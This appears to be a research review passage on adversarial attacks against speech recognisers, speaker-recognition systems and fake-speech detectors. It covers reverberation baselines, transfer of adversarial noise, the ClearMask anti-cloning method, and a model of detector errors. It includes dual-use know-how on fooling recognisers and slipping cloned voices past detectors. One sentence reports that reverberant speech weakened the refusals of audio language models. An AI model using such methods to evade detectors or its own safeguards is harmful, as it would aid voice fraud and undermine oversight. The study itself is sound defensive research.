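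### How much harm an ordinary room does

An attack's effect should be measured against a baseline, because speech systems make mistakes in rooms even when no one is attacking them. In *Whisper-RIR-Mega*, Goswami (2026) ran 1,600 sentences through five sizes of the speech recogniser Whisper, first clean and then with simulated room reverberation.

| Whisper model | Sentences with an error | Wrong characters |
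|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 54.9% → 70.4% | 3.72% → 7.52% |
| Base | 46.5% → 57.9% | 3.08% → 4.88% |
| Small | 35.9% → 43.3% | 2.05% → 3.04% |
| Medium | 30.1% → 36.0% | 1.90% → 2.38% |
| Large-v3 | 29.0% → 31.3% | 3.07% → 4.51% |

The paper almost certainly mislabels the middle column as word error rates. The column probably gives the share of sentences with at least one error. All ten values correspond to whole numbers out of 1,600, and the clean figure for Whisper small is about seven times the 5.20% that Goswami measured for the same model in *RIR-Mega-Speech*.

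On that reading, reverberation caused errors in another 15.5 of every 100 sentences for the smallest model and 2.3 for the largest. Character errors didn't follow the same pattern. Large-v3 got more characters wrong than the medium model, and reverberation raised its character error rate three times as much. A few very long wrong transcripts could explain this, but the results still don't justify concluding that a larger model is always less affected by reverberation.

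These results fit those of Saini and colleagues, who found that the word error rate of leading recognisers rose by nearly six points on reverberant speech with a little noise. An untargeted attack that adds five points therefore raises the error rate about as much as the acoustics of a living room do.

This baseline matters little for targeted attacks on speech recognition, because ordinary room reverberation will almost never produce the specific wrong sentence an attacker wants. In *RIR-Mega-Speech*, Goswami found that the errors in the worst transcripts were mostly small substitutions, such as "bat" transcribed as "bad", and missing words such as "the".

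When an attacker tries many rooms and keeps the most damaging one, the result should be compared with the worst result from the same number of random tries. The 25 worst of Goswami's 1,500 reverberant recordings had word error rates above 50%, mostly with a T60 above 0.8 seconds and a direct-to-reverberant ratio below −5 decibels. At that rate, 100 random pairs of sentence and room would include at least one equally bad failure about 81% of the time. Not all of these failures were due to the room, since two of the eight recordings that Goswami checked by ear contained stumbles or half-finished words.

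Few comparable figures exist for current speaker-recognition models, and the models differ so much that an average would mean little. In *Speaker Retrieval in the Wild*, the large version of TitaNet failed even in ordinary rooms, so almost any reverberation attack would seem effective against it.

### Noise made for one speech recogniser

Most research on transfer concerns added noise, and the early results in speech recognition were discouraging for attackers. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, includes a test that used the recogniser's second most likely transcript as the target, which should have been easy to reach. Faint noise transferred to other models only 6.5% of the time. Noise that distorted the recording more and raised the original model's confidence in the wrong transcript transferred 40% of the time.

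In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues investigated why attacks rarely transfer between speech recognisers. They started with DeepSpeech, but targeted transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed. They then built a much smaller recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine and trained five copies in exactly the same way. Noise made for one copy caused another to output the digit the attacker had chosen 42% of the time. Next they changed one part of the design at a time and retrained all five copies.

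| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences of words | 4% |
| Learned layers in place of hand-designed frequency features | 60% |
| No recurrent layer, which carries information from one frame to the next | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording, instead of one character per frame | 99% |

Longer targets transfer less often because every word in them has to transfer. If each word had a 42% chance of transferring, independently of the others, a four-word target would transfer only about 3% of the time.

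The last row matters most for reverberation. Keyword spotters, speaker-identification systems and fake-speech detectors all give one answer for a whole recording, so noise failing to transfer between full speech recognisers is poor evidence that these systems are safe. Some results from outside speech recognition show more transfer. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports average transfer ratios of 0.48 to 0.77 between three networks that classify everyday sounds. *QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on speaker recognition that relies on transfer and makes no queries to the target.

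An attack that transfers between models may still fail when the sound is played in a room. The everyday-sound experiment altered spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. When the researchers attacked the waveform directly, even the simplest filter, a change in volume, undid the attack. Multiplying the altered waveform by a small random number restored the correct label.

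### Models with a common ancestor

Speech recognisers have since become more alike. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) added noise to recordings of 85 sentences, about 30 decibels below the speech, to fool Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, two recognisers that learn from unlabelled speech before being trained to transcribe. They then tested the same altered recordings on 12 other models.

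Transcripts from six models with the same kind of pretraining matched the attacker's sentence at a rate of 50% to 81%, measured as one minus the word error rate. The rate was about 20% for two models pretrained with different data and 6% to 7.5% for the four without such pretraining. Olivier and colleagues suggest that this kind of pretraining leads separate models to rely on similar features of the sound.

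Ruining a transcript was much easier than making a model output the attacker's chosen sentence. Even the four models that resisted the targeted attack had word error rates of 63% to 91% on the altered recordings. One of them already had a rate of 21.7% on clean speech, but ordinary mistakes cannot explain most of the errors.

Attacks also transfer well from a model to others trained from it. Many organisations take a public speech recogniser, train it further on their own recordings and keep the result private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) made noise using only the public versions of four recognisers, without querying the private ones, and tested it on privately trained versions in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The noise raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, although it was at least 27 decibels below the speech.

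Nafez and colleagues then trained the private models to resist noise generated using the public models they were derived from. This reduced the error rate under attack to 27.8% but raised it on clean speech from 16.4% to 18.9%. An attacker who knew about the defence could train a substitute model in the same way and use it to generate the noise. Nafez and colleagues tested this attack on six combinations of model and language, and the word error rate was 37% to 49%.

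Many fake-speech detectors are also built on the same model, wav2vec 2.0. These include the two better detectors in Luong and colleagues' study, the best detector in the ReplayDF tests, and the one that Müller and colleagues retrained for *DeePen*. A reverberation tuned to one of them might well work against the others, although nobody seems to have tried this. Because these detectors share a starting point, three of them missing the same reverberant fakes would be closer to one result than to three independent ones.

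### Would optimised reverberation transfer better than noise?

Abdullah and colleagues say that signal-processing attacks do transfer between speech recognisers. These attacks, much like the reverberation of an ordinary room, change the sound without using one model's gradients.

Optimised reverberation combines the two approaches. The ordinary reverberation in AdvReverb's output would probably cause some errors in most models. But the part that makes one model give the attacker's chosen output is roughly as faint as the noise in the transfer experiments, and it may transfer to other models no better than that noise did.

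Few studies have directly tested whether a filter's effect carries over to other classifiers. VoiceBlock's changing filter hid speakers from a recognition system that was not used to train it, and *ClearMask* gives more detailed results. Both aim to make a voice unrecognisable, which is easier than producing a chosen wrong output. No published study appears to have optimised reverberation to produce a chosen wrong output on one model and then tested the recording on another.

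### Protecting a voice from several cloning systems

Reverberation is only one part of ClearMask. A cloning system converts a sample of someone's voice into an embedding, then generates speech to match it. ClearMask aims to corrupt that embedding without knowing which system the cloner will use, and it does so in three stages:

1. Divide the sound into 1,025 narrow frequency bands, and delete the 12 whose removal most changes the spectrogram that cloning systems take as input.
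2. Change the texture of the sound with a style-transfer program, which describes a recording's style as a list of numbers. Flip the signs of those that disturb the embedding most for the least audible damage, and stop at a fixed limit on distortion.
3. Add a short optimised reverberation.

The last two stages use three public voice encoders as stand-ins for the unknown one, and add up the disturbance to each:

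Σᵢ λᵢ ‖Eᵢ(x′) − Eᵢ(x)‖

Here x is the original recording, x′ the protected one, Eᵢ an encoder and λᵢ a weight that makes embeddings of different sizes comparable.

The researchers tested the result on three other cloning systems. The table gives the percentage of clones that a speaker-verification model rejected. Attack-VC and AntiFake are earlier methods that protect a voice by adding noise to it.

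| Protection | YourTTS | DiffVC | AGAIN-VC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 6.6% | 11.3% |
| Deleted frequencies only | 75.6% | 71.3% | 84.0% |
| Changed style only | 68.0% | 70.6% | 82.2% |
| Reverberation only | 83.5% | 88.4% | 95.0% |
| All three | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Attack-VC | 64.2% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| AntiFake | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

Reverberation was the most effective single stage, and it worked on all three unfamiliar systems. The differences in rejection rate between the systems are misleading, because they also depend on how closely the clones matched the real voice to begin with. The verification model rejects a clone whose similarity to the real voice is below 0.25. AGAIN-VC's clones had the highest rejection rate, but their average similarity was only 0.37 before reverberation. Reverberation lowered the average by 0.21 for AGAIN-VC, 0.34 for DiffVC and 0.39 for YourTTS.

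The table also gives reason to doubt that reverberation transfers unusually well. Deleting frequencies stopped more than 70% of clones without using an encoder, which suggests that many large changes to a voice will disrupt a cloning system. AntiFake, which adds noise, transferred as well as the complete ClearMask. Both optimise against several encoders, whereas Attack-VC uses one. Optimising against several models may therefore matter more than the choice between noise and reverberation.

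Listeners rated ClearMask's sound quality 4.26 and AntiFake's 2.41 on a scale from 1 (very noisy) to 5 (no noticeable noise).

ClearMask with all three stages also worked against two commercial services. The verification model rejected 99.2% of ElevenLabs clones and 98.3% of Play.ht clones made from protected speech, compared with 1.0% and 0% for unprotected speech. The researchers did not test reverberation alone on these services. In a listening test, 28 people judged clones of unprotected speech to be the same voice as the original or a similar one in more than 90% of responses. For clones of protected speech, the figure was below 2%.

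The protected clones sounded hoarse and unstable, according to the researchers. ClearMask may therefore succeed partly by breaking the cloning process.

Reverberation can also affect systems with a broader task. In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) found that reverberant speech weakened the refusals of all five audio language models they tested.

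### Why detectors err in opposite directions

Reverberation can raise error rates in many fake-speech detectors, but the kind of error can differ between them. In Luong and colleagues' tests, it helped fakes pass as real, while in *Proteus* and the echo tests of *DeePen* it mostly made real speech look fake. An attacker who adds reverberation to a cloned voice might therefore get it past one detector but make it easier to catch with another.

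The two explanations from the earlier tests, hidden synthesis traces and a learned link between reverberation and one label, could both apply to the same detector. A simple model shows how they could combine. Suppose a detector computes a score, where high means fake:

score = a × (synthesis traces) + b × (reverberation)

Real speech has no synthesis traces. Let a fake have traces of strength 1, and let reverberation of strength 1 hide a share h of them. Adding that reverberation then changes the scores as follows:

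change for real speech = b
change for fake speech = b − ah

Suppose a = 1, reverberation hides 60% of the traces (h = 0.6), and the detector labels anything scoring above 0.5 as fake. Dry real speech scores 0 and a dry fake scores 1. If the detector has learned nothing about reverberation, then reverberation adds nothing to the score (b = 0), and the reverberant fake scores 0.4 and passes as real. If most of the fakes in the training data sounded reverberant, b might be 0.7. Reverberant real speech then scores 0.7 and the reverberant fake scores 1.1, so the detector labels both as fake. Reverberation hides the traces equally well in both cases, but the training data determine whether the detector misses reverberant fakes or flags reverberant real speech.

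ReplayDF offers the best evidence that training matters this much. On the same re-recorded speech, the model trained on ODSS accepted many fakes as real, while models with the same architecture trained on ASVspoof 2019 labelled nearly everything as fake. The training data must explain the difference, although the models may have been responding to something other than reverberation.

It is harder to tell whether the ODSS version failed because of hidden traces. Its accuracy on real speech barely changed after re-recording, which fits either a b of about zero or a negative b. If the detector had learned to treat the sound of a room as a sign of real speech, scores for real recordings would have moved further in the correct direction, but accuracy was already near 100% and could not have shown this. Publishing the scores would help distinguish the two cases.

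Some detectors probably combine both effects. After retraining removed most of the *DeePen* detector's false alarms on echoed speech, the detector missed more echoed fakes. Its learned association between echo and fakes may have masked the fact that echo also hides some of the traces of fakery.

After Luong and colleagues' retraining, which should have brought b close to zero, the Conformer still had a higher error rate on reverberant fakes than on dry ones, as expected if reverberation hides traces. The AASIST detector trained on simulated rooms showed no such increase. Chance differences between training runs could explain the discrepancy.

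A cleaner experiment would change the learned link on purpose, as the researchers behind *The Watermark Shortcut* did with watermarks. Start with real recordings and make each fake by passing one of them through a speech synthesiser, so that the two classes have the same words, speakers and original rooms. Then train three versions of a detector that differ only in which clips have added reverberation, and test them on new clips with and without the reverberation of unfamiliar rooms. The two explanations predict different changes in the scores:

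| Training clips with reverberation | If reverberation only hides traces | If the detector only learns a link |
|---|---|---|
| Real speech only | Fakes look more real, real speech does not change | Both look more real |
| Fakes only | Fakes look more real, real speech does not change | Both look more fake |
| Half of each | Fakes look more real, real speech does not change | Neither changes |

If both mechanisms operate, the change for real speech gives b directly, and subtracting the change for fakes gives the effect of hidden traces. Researchers would need to train each version several times, since Müller and colleagues' results varied widely between runs. They should also repeat the experiment with a detector that does not start from wav2vec 2.0, since the answer might hold only for that family of models.
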